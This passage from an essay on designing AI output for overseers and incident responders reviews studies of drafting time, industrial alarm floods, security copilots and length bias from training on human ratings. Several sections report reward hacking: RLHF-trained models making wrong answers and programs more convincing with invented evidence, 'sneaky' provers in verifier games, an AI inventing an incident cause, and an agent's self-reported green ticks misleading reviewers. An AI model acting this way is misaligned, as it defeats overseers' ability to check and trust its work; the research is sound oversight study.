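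He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as written by AI still took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance, so length can't fully explain the delay. Correcting errors doesn't seem to explain it either, since AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than others. But the figure includes waiting as well as working time, and the AI may have been used for changes that were harder to review in other ways.

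*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports how long 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital took to send 919 replies, and compares each reply with the AI's draft. The table shows median times, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| How the clinician replied | Time before starting | Time writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
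| Started with the draft but kept less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Used a short draft (about 34 words) | 56 seconds | 43 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Used a medium draft (about 53 words) | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Used a long draft (about 100 words) | 55 seconds | 145 seconds | 198 seconds |

The second row gives a rough idea of how much time an unsuitable draft adds. Clinicians who started with a draft and discarded most of it took 14 seconds longer than those who started with a blank page, though this difference could be due to chance. When clinicians used the draft, they spent less time writing but took longer to start, and overall they were no faster than those who started with a blank page (153 seconds against 157).

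Replies took much longer in total when the drafts were longer, but probably not because of reading time. Clinicians took about 55 seconds to start a reply whether the draft was short or long. The long drafts had about 66 more words, which would take 17 seconds to read, but the total time was 81 seconds longer, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as more editing or more complicated patient questions. Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, so this comparison can't show that shortening a draft would save 81 seconds.

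A shorter draft may also create a different kind of work, because the reviewer has to add what it leaves out. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. On average, only 7% of the content in drafts from three small, unadapted models matched the clinicians' replies, but the drafts covered 26% of what the clinicians wanted to say. After the researchers trained the models on clinicians' past replies, there was less to delete, because 15% of the content matched, but more to add, because the drafts covered only 16% of what the clinicians wanted to say.

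The researchers didn't time anyone, and their main score counts an addition and a deletion as equal work. Omissions are hard to notice, so a draft with less to delete could still take longer to correct if it leaves things out.

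## What changes when people must respond to an urgent incident?

A minute's delay in answering a patient's message rarely matters, but during an urgent incident the damage continues while people read. They may have to act before they have read everything an AI could tell them. How much they need to know depends on how far the incident response has progressed.

### What responders need at each stage

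The table applies five common stages of incident response to the website whose database has run out of connections.

| Stage | What the engineer must decide | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something wrong, and how urgent is it? | How many requests fail, since when, and for which customers |
| Diagnose | Which cause is most likely? | What changed recently, and a fact that separates this cause from others |
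| Contain | What will stop the damage now? | An action, its risks and how to reverse it |
| Recover | Is the website working again? | Whether requests succeed and the database has free connections |
| Review | Why did it happen, and how can we prevent it? | A full timeline, including rejected explanations and failed fixes |

The stages can overlap. The engineer might contain the outage by undoing the configuration change before knowing for certain that the change caused it.

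A complete record is useful for reviewing a security incident afterwards but can get in the way during the response. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* that the summary of a finished incident goes to affected staff, auditors and lawyers, and also teaches other analysts about new threats. These readers need different details, and an omission can have legal consequences. While an incident is still open, its record may contain contradictory or outdated statements because analysts write down their hypotheses as they work. Someone who reads all of it in the middle of an outage has to work out which statements still hold.

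In the first minutes, the engineer may do better to act first and read later. Suppose that undoing the change and checking the result takes three minutes, and that reading the long report takes five but always reveals the true cause, which then takes three minutes to fix. Reading first ends the outage after eight minutes. Acting first ends it after three minutes if the change caused the outage and after 11 if it didn't. With a 70% chance that the change was the cause, acting first takes 5.4 minutes on average.

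More generally, if a is the time each attempt takes, r the reading time and p the chance that the first attempt works, acting first is faster on average when

p > a / (a + r)

In the example, that means any chance above 37.5%. So even a perfectly accurate report can be worth postponing. The calculation assumes that a wrong attempt does no harm. If it could make things worse, the engineer needs to be more certain before acting.

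### Two alarm floods

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a wrong action made things worse. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

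More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no system for suppressing unimportant signals so that operators could concentrate on the significant ones.

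The operators failed to recognise several signs of the open valve. Under the plant's procedures, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe below the valve meant that the valve was open, and the temperature reached 285°F (141°C). Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled water at the bottom of the reactor building. But a gauge seemed to show that the reactor system had plenty of water. About four and a half minutes into the accident, an operator cut back the emergency water supply, which made the shortage worse and helped to wreck the reactor.

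The number of alarms is only part of the explanation, because the operators saw the high temperature and explained it away. The pipe had run at close to 200°F before, when a valve was leaking slightly, so a high reading had become uninformative, like a frequent false alarm. The operators had also been trained to worry about too much water, not too little. And when a light on the panel went off, they thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had lost the electric power that held it open. People reviewing an AI agent's work were similarly misled by green ticks that reflected the agent's own account of what it had done.

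The second alarm flood was much faster. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several processing units. An explosion followed about five hours later and injured 26 people, none of them seriously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. The system classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the classification barely helped the operators decide which to handle first.

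The Milford Haven operators missed another faulty valve, which had stuck shut but appeared open on their display. Liquid built up, overflowed into the system that burns off waste gas and broke a pipe there. HSE also criticised the displays for lacking an overview of the process, which might have shown the operators that more liquid was going in than coming out.

In both accidents, people needed to notice that one reading contradicted another, and the flood of alarms left them less attention for that. An exhaustive AI report could also make a contradiction easy to miss. But alarms that need a response keep arriving, whereas a report stays on the screen and can begin with its main finding. A closer parallel would be an AI system that posts a new message every few seconds while the engineer is still working on the last one.

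### Limits on alarm rates

Industry responded to such floods by setting limits on how often alarms may interrupt an operator. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published the best-known guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes overload of control-room operators as a frequent factor in industrial disasters.

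According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, EEMUA 191 calls for an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, a maker of industrial control systems, gives slightly looser typical targets.

| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
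| Average alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes, and considers it over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at about 26 times the ten-alarm threshold. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with 300 or 400 alarms on an ordinary day. For one incident there, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or almost 12 a minute.

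These limits are rules of thumb, because the time an alarm takes depends on what the operator must do about it. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, operators may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple, such as one that requires starting a spare pump. Above that rate, they are likely to miss important alarms. The targets are also hard to meet. In the mid-2000s, only about a third of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation.

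IChemE's definition of an alarm may be more useful for AI output than the numbers are. Under that definition, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. A fact that requires no action can stay in a log, where operators can find it if they need it. Many of the caveats and alternatives in an exhaustive answer would not be alarms under this rule.

### A crew that worked through the messages

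People can sometimes deal with a long series of warnings. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The cockpit's monitoring system then displayed dozens of messages, many with a procedure to follow.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated the accident, reported that the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures. They landed back in Singapore, and nobody was hurt.

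Several things made this possible. The pilots contained the danger before they completed the diagnosis. They confirmed that they could control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, then chose to circle while they worked through the messages. The cockpit also had five pilots instead of the usual three for such a flight, because one captain was assessing the crew and another was supervising the assessment. Some could fly and work through procedures while others checked the aircraft's condition. The monitoring system also ranked its messages by importance.

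The crew also judged the procedures before deciding whether to follow them. When one called for moving fuel between tanks, they decided not to, because they doubted the integrity of the damaged fuel system.

Spare time doesn't fully explain the Qantas crew's success, because the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still failed. The Qantas crew had a better idea of what had gone wrong, and most of the messages they received led to a specific check or action. Their success also depended on the aircraft staying stable. With an uncontrolled fire on board, they would have had to land without finishing the procedures.

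### Microsoft's trial with IT administrators

The most favourable evidence on AI help for responders comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, studied Security Copilot, an AI assistant that finds and summarises information from logs, policies and alerts. They recruited freelancers online and randomly gave half access to Copilot. The 181 participants investigated failed sign-ins, explained the effects of security policies and worked out why devices were breaking company rules. They could earn more by being both fast and accurate, and everyone could search the web or use other AI tools.

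Participants with Copilot averaged 6.97 points out of 11, and those without it averaged 5.18, so Copilot raised scores by 34.5%. It also reduced the time needed to reach a given level of accuracy by 30%. The benefit depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 1.80 out of 4 | 2.01 out of 4 | +25% |
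| Select all that apply | 2.71 out of 4 | 3.30 out of 4 | −24% |
| Written answer | 0.67 out of 3 | 1.66 out of 3 | −61% |

More than half of the overall gain (0.99 of 1.79 points) came from the three written answers. An AI grader scored these by counting the key facts in each, so more complete answers scored higher. That is a reasonable way to grade a report for the review stage, but an answer with more facts wouldn't necessarily lead to a better decision during an outage.

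The questions with one right answer are closest in form to choosing between a few possible actions. Copilot users took longer to answer these, and their small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Bono and Xu suggest that people lost time waiting for Copilot to respond and learning to use it. Without the first of these questions, the slowdown was 11% and no longer statistically significant.

The 30% time saving is partly an estimate. The researchers used the relationship between time and accuracy in the group without Copilot to predict how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot users' scores. This method works only if taking longer makes people more accurate, but on the questions with one right answer, the slower participants in that group tended to be less accurate.

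About half the participants had a year or less of experience managing devices, so the results may not apply to expert responders. Bono and Xu found no significant difference between more and less experienced participants. But they cite an earlier Microsoft trial on investigating security incidents, in which Copilot improved the quality of novices' work by 35% and professionals' work by only 7%.

Participants overestimated how much time they had saved, as METR's programmers did, although here the saving was real. Copilot saved its users about 18 minutes on average, but 42% of them thought it had saved them more than 30. All the users wanted it for their next such task.

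The trial shows that reading AI output can be worth the time. But we can't tell whether shorter or longer answers from Copilot would have helped more, because Microsoft didn't vary their length. It compared people who had Copilot with people who didn't, and a quarter of those without it said they had used another AI tool.

### Security teams at work

Microsoft has also studied security teams in live operation, but without assigning Copilot at random. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't. The data covered 95,522 security incidents, all resolved within 12 hours.

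By the third month after adoption, Copilot was associated with a 30% reduction in the time analysts took to resolve an incident, or about 17 minutes off the adopters' previous average of 58. There was no clear difference in the first two months, perhaps because teams needed time to learn the tool. The 30% reduction was barely statistically significant. When the researchers stopped excluding the shortest incidents, the reduction shrank to 23% and was no longer statistically significant.

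The researchers acknowledge that something other than Copilot could explain the improvement. A security team that gets a bigger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. The organisations that expected to benefit most were the most likely to buy it, so others might gain less.

Resolving incidents faster is only an improvement if analysts still resolve them correctly. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at how often analysts had to reopen an incident. In their main analysis, which left out organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, Copilot was associated with a 68% fall in the probability of reopening by the third month. With those organisations included, the fall was 19% and could have been due to chance. Other versions of the analysis gave falls of 70% to 74%, but these weren't statistically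 significant either. The results are weak but encouraging evidence that analysts didn't become less accurate when they worked faster.

### AI-written summaries of finished incidents

Google's study of incident summaries is more directly about AI writing. Kramer and colleagues recruited 18 of the company's security analysts and selected 50 closed incidents, such as malware infections and leaked passwords. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a new summary of each incident from its full record, excluding the original summary. That model dates from 2024 and is now well out of date.

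Analysts then compared the AI's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They pointed out factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and missing details in 35%. In one case, the AI wrote that the company was working with a manufacturer when it wasn't. An auditor might catch such an error later, but during an incident it could lead a responder to think that somebody else was already fixing the problem.

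The analysts called 33 AI summaries (16%) too wordy and only two of them too short. The AI summaries had a median length of 349 characters, or roughly 60 words, compared with 264 characters for the human ones. The analysts mainly complained about sentences that added nothing, such as a statement that security systems had detected the incident. Experts can apparently find even a 60-word summary too long if part of it is useless to them. But the AI summaries also included details that the human ones lacked, and analysts praised their completeness in 41% of comparisons.

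Summaries that analysts wrote by editing an AI draft did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 11%. Some of this advantage may have nothing to do with AI, because analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, whereas participants edited the drafts for a study. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the new summaries that participants also wrote from scratch.

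Editing an AI draft took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Both times included learning about an unfamiliar incident, which may have hidden a real saving for analysts who already know the case. Some participants thought checking the AI's facts cancelled out the benefit. One said editing took longer than starting again when the AI made things up, which is consistent with the time-saving condition.

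### AI diagnoses and time pressure

Summarising a closed incident is easier than finding the cause of an open one. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes a test by ClickHouse, a database company, which gave several leading AI models of 2025 the monitoring data from a demonstration application with planted faults. None of the models consistently found the causes without human guidance, and one made up a cause and then tried to prove it. Investigations took between about one and 45 minutes.

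The same models consistently wrote good first drafts of reports on the causes of incidents, so a well-written report is poor evidence that its diagnosis is right.

In the other test, Tomasz Szandała compared three older models with human engineers on eight simulated failures. With a simple prompt, the models were right 44% to 58% of the time and the engineers 62%. With better prompts, the models reached 60% to 74%, while the engineers scored over 80%. Newer models may well do better. Even a 58% chance of being right would justify acting first in the earlier example, provided that a wrong attempt did no harm. Neither test measured how well engineers do when they work with an AI, so we don't know how often they would have caught its mistakes.

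Experiments suggest that the best form of AI help under time pressure depends on the person. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), people solved a series of logic puzzles with different forms of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used the help, and some forms helped more under time pressure than without it. People who tended to overrely on the AI also used these forms differently from people who didn't.

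Urgency complicates the advice to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. An initial judgement can protect against overreliance, but it takes time that a responder may not have. If the AI is usually right and a wrong action is easy to reverse, showing its answer immediately may be better. The delay may be worthwhile if the responder tends to accept wrong answers, or is considering an action like cutting off a reactor's emergency water. Experiments with logic puzzles can't establish when the delay is worthwhile for experienced engineers, who may recognise a wrong diagnosis because they have handled similar outages before.

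## Does training on human ratings make answers harder to check?

An engineer in an outage can ask an AI for a shorter report, but training shapes how the AI writes by default. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. In experiments, this made answers longer and wrong answers more convincing. Training a model purely to get the right answer can also make its work harder to check.

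### From ratings to longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to predict these choices.
3. The AI model writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that score highly.

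If answers A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the reward model's predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^[R(B) − R(A)])

The last step usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, or odds of 1.257 to 1, and the model is equally likely to write either before this step. In theory, full training raises those odds to the power of 1/λ. If λ is 0.04, they become 1.257²⁵, or about 300 to 1, so the model writes the longer answer more than 99% of the time. Real training stops short of this and also rewards other qualities, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

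Both numbers come from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small language models on three sets of preferences. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
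| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Votes on a technical question site | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| AI-generated preferences about conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Training on the human ratings more than doubled the length of answers, and the added length accounted for almost all of the gain in reward. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. These answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as after ordinary training, which suggests that much of the extra text from ordinary training did little to raise the judge's preference rate.

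Reward models seem to rely on length because it is an easy clue. Their most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly tracked length. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. With the human ratings, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With the technical questions, it led to 148-token answers, which the AI judge preferred to the ordinary 257-token answers 57% of the time.

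### Scores that correct for length

AI judges have a similar bias, which matters because developers use them to compare models. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for as much detail as possible, and its answers won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked it to be concise, its answers won 22.9%.

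To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which AI model answered, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates, which narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The corrected rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them (the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). But those voters may also be biased, as the Word Scramble players were when they took the number of suggestions as a sign of good advice.

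Answer length still affected the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions.

The problem has persisted since these early experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways that models earn high rewards without doing what developers want, describes length bias across training methods. Length bias also occurs in reward models that score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets and found that the models' answers were often much longer than necessary.

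### Wrong answers that look right

Longer answers would do little harm if people could still tell which ones were wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF changes people's ability to tell. They asked people to judge a model's output from before and after RLHF, without saying which version had produced it.

In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

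For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on general chatbot preferences and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
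|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one case, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers.

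People worked at least as hard to check the model's answers after it was trained. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages for the questions averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at the pace used earlier. People had time to read only about a fifth of a passage, so the results apply best to overseers who are short of time.

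The trained models seem to have become better at passing the checks that people made. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs were more tangled, which made people rely on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

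These models were small and are now old. Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise true correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem. Better ratings might help, for instance if raters saw sources and quotations without an AI's verdict, as in the DeepMind fact-checking study. The 2026 survey still lists fabricated reasoning and excessive length among the four main forms of reward hacking.

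### Critics that list more problems

Developers can also help raters by having another AI criticise the answer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found many more flaws in summaries when they saw these critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested the approach on computer code with a model called CriticGPT.

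In "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques by AI models, including CriticGPT, with critiques by other contractors. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to contain invented bugs or trivial complaints.

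The researchers could control this tradeoff without retraining CriticGPT. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of passages criticised

Raising m favoured longer critiques, which reported more real problems but also more invented ones. The settings McAleese and colleagues tried produced critiques with an average of two to five criticised passages. They don't know which setting would be best for training.

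The best setting for an overseer depends on how long a comment takes to check and how much time a missed bug would waste. Suppose checking a comment takes two minutes. If missing the bug would waste an hour, a comment is worth including when it has more than a 3.3% chance of being right (2 divided by 60). If missing it would waste only ten minutes, the threshold is 20%. Both thresholds should be higher if reviewers sometimes believe false comments and change code that already works.

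Human reviewers can remove some of the false comments. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted parts of it, and the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own while being about as thorough.

Critic models can also show how much ordinary ratings miss. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. But a reviewer would still have to check about four of CriticGPT's reports to find one substantial problem.

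### Answers that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's answers easier to check. They first trained the model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

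OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports how well people could check solutions from a model trained only to get correct answers. Reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate as the training went on, making nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. Human ratings played no part in this training, so they can't have caused the problem.

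This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that training for correctness misled people less, but the two experiments measured different things. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, while Kirchner and colleagues measured people's accuracy and speed on right and wrong solutions together. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their mathematics model until its solutions had become very strange.

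Kirchner and colleagues' alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns rewards for incorrect ones that do.

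The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

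The method worked when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. It worked poorly when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, or as large as the prover. A verifier apparently has to be weak enough to need clear solutions but strong enough to follow them.

Training for clarity also achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this shortfall by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it.

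The translator's solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's reached 22.3%. The translated solutions also tended to become shorter and better organised during training. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the solutions on people.

A translator could make a wrong answer persuasive, much as one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers to exam problems. Kim and Lee guard against this by rewarding a convincing translation only when the solver's answer is right. But this method requires known answers, which are rarely available for something like an incident report.

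### Does writing more make the AI itself less accurate?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that long answers make AI models worse at solving problems. If so, shorter answers would give overseers less to read and fewer errors to catch. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When Hakim asked large models for brief answers to these problems, their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% and their median response length fell from 197 tokens to 78. Small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points.

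These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Hakim selected the problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change to the instructions might have improved the results. Also, unlike the ordinary instructions, the instructions for brief answers to multiple-choice questions asked for a letter. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer. In a manual check of 200 random responses, the program read 98.5% correctly, but mistakes could be more common on problems selected for low scores.

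Brevity didn't help everywhere. On reading comprehension, the gap between small and large models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 percentage points. Across all the selected problems, large models also did worse when they gave only an answer (61.7%) than when they gave a brief explanation. Hakim suggests that training on human ratings led large models to write too much, but the experiment didn't test this.

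*The Virtues of Brevity* reports that, for models that reason at length before answering, choosing the shortest of several solutions to a problem is a highly effective way to pick a good one. This may be because models write more when they are struggling. If so, shortening a long solution wouldn't make it correct.

### What a length penalty can remove

The simplest remedy for long answers is to subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a small model, using

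adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where λ is now the strength of the length penalty. The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. For an overseer, this could be a bad exchange, because a confident wrong answer is harder to catch than one that expresses appropriate doubt.

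Longer answers also often contain more real content, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. A flat length penalty deducts as much for a useless sentence as for an important caveat of the same length. With λ set to 8, the highest value in the experiment, a 25-token caveat lowers the score by two points. Training will tend to remove the caveat unless it adds more than two points to the reward model's score, and it won't add that much if the reward model was trained on ratings from people who didn't realise why the caveat matters. In the study of everyday questions, merely telling models that the user preferred short answers made them leave out critical information more often.

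Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. One reason is that researchers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained with it learns to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking these new answers for changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. Missing caveats would need a separate check, because an answer can be short, correct and suitably cautious in tone but still omit a warning the reader needs.

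## How should AI output be designed for overseers and responders?

A length penalty discourages important caveats as much as useless sentences, so somebody has to decide what an overseer needs to see. The rules below are one way to do that. Nobody has tested them together, and much of the evidence comes from other fields, so they are starting points for a team to test on its own work.

### Start with the decision

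An output should open with the decision the overseer must make and how urgent it is. Hospitals do something similar when one doctor hands patients over to the next shift. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the I-PASS handover format, which has five parts in a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by the receiver. The new doctor learns how sick the patient is before hearing the history.

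The main I-PASS study, published in 2014, covered nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. This is some of the best evidence that a fixed message format can prevent harm in real work. But the hospitals introduced the format as part of a larger package, and the study compared periods before and after the change, so the order of the items may explain only part of the improvement. I-PASS also organises messages but does not necessarily shorten them.

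Later studies have found clearer improvements in handovers than in patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the intervention, but outcomes such as readmissions did not differ significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports that every part of the handover improved at a Sudanese teaching hospital, despite shortages of supplies and money.

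The main difficulty in hospitals is getting people to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES* describes a study in which an electronic template raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An AI system can follow a template every time, but it may fill a field with a guess because the template has a space for it.

Opening a message with the decision to be made misleads the overseer when the AI has misidentified that decision. If an intruder has broken into the website, a message that opens with "Undo the configuration change?" directs the engineer to the wrong problem. The opening line should therefore include an option to say that the problem lies elsewhere.

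### Show evidence before the verdict

AI output can open with the decision the overseer has to make without giving the AI's answer first. In the DeepMind study, quotations without a verdict helped people check facts, at least until they had practised. A stronger measure is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. For others, the researchers delayed the AI's help in one of three ways: people had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or first make their own decision, which they could then change.

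| | AI help at once | AI help delayed | No AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Delaying the AI's help reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, since people without AI still did much better than people with delayed help on the meals the AI got wrong. The three kinds of delay had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

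Delay didn't improve overall accuracy either. Judging from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people who had to wait for its help picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw it immediately. On those figures, delay improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is very rough, and a lower one makes sense where wrong answers do much more harm than right answers do good.

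Committing first also fails when an urgent incident leaves no time for it.

### State assumptions and what the AI did not find

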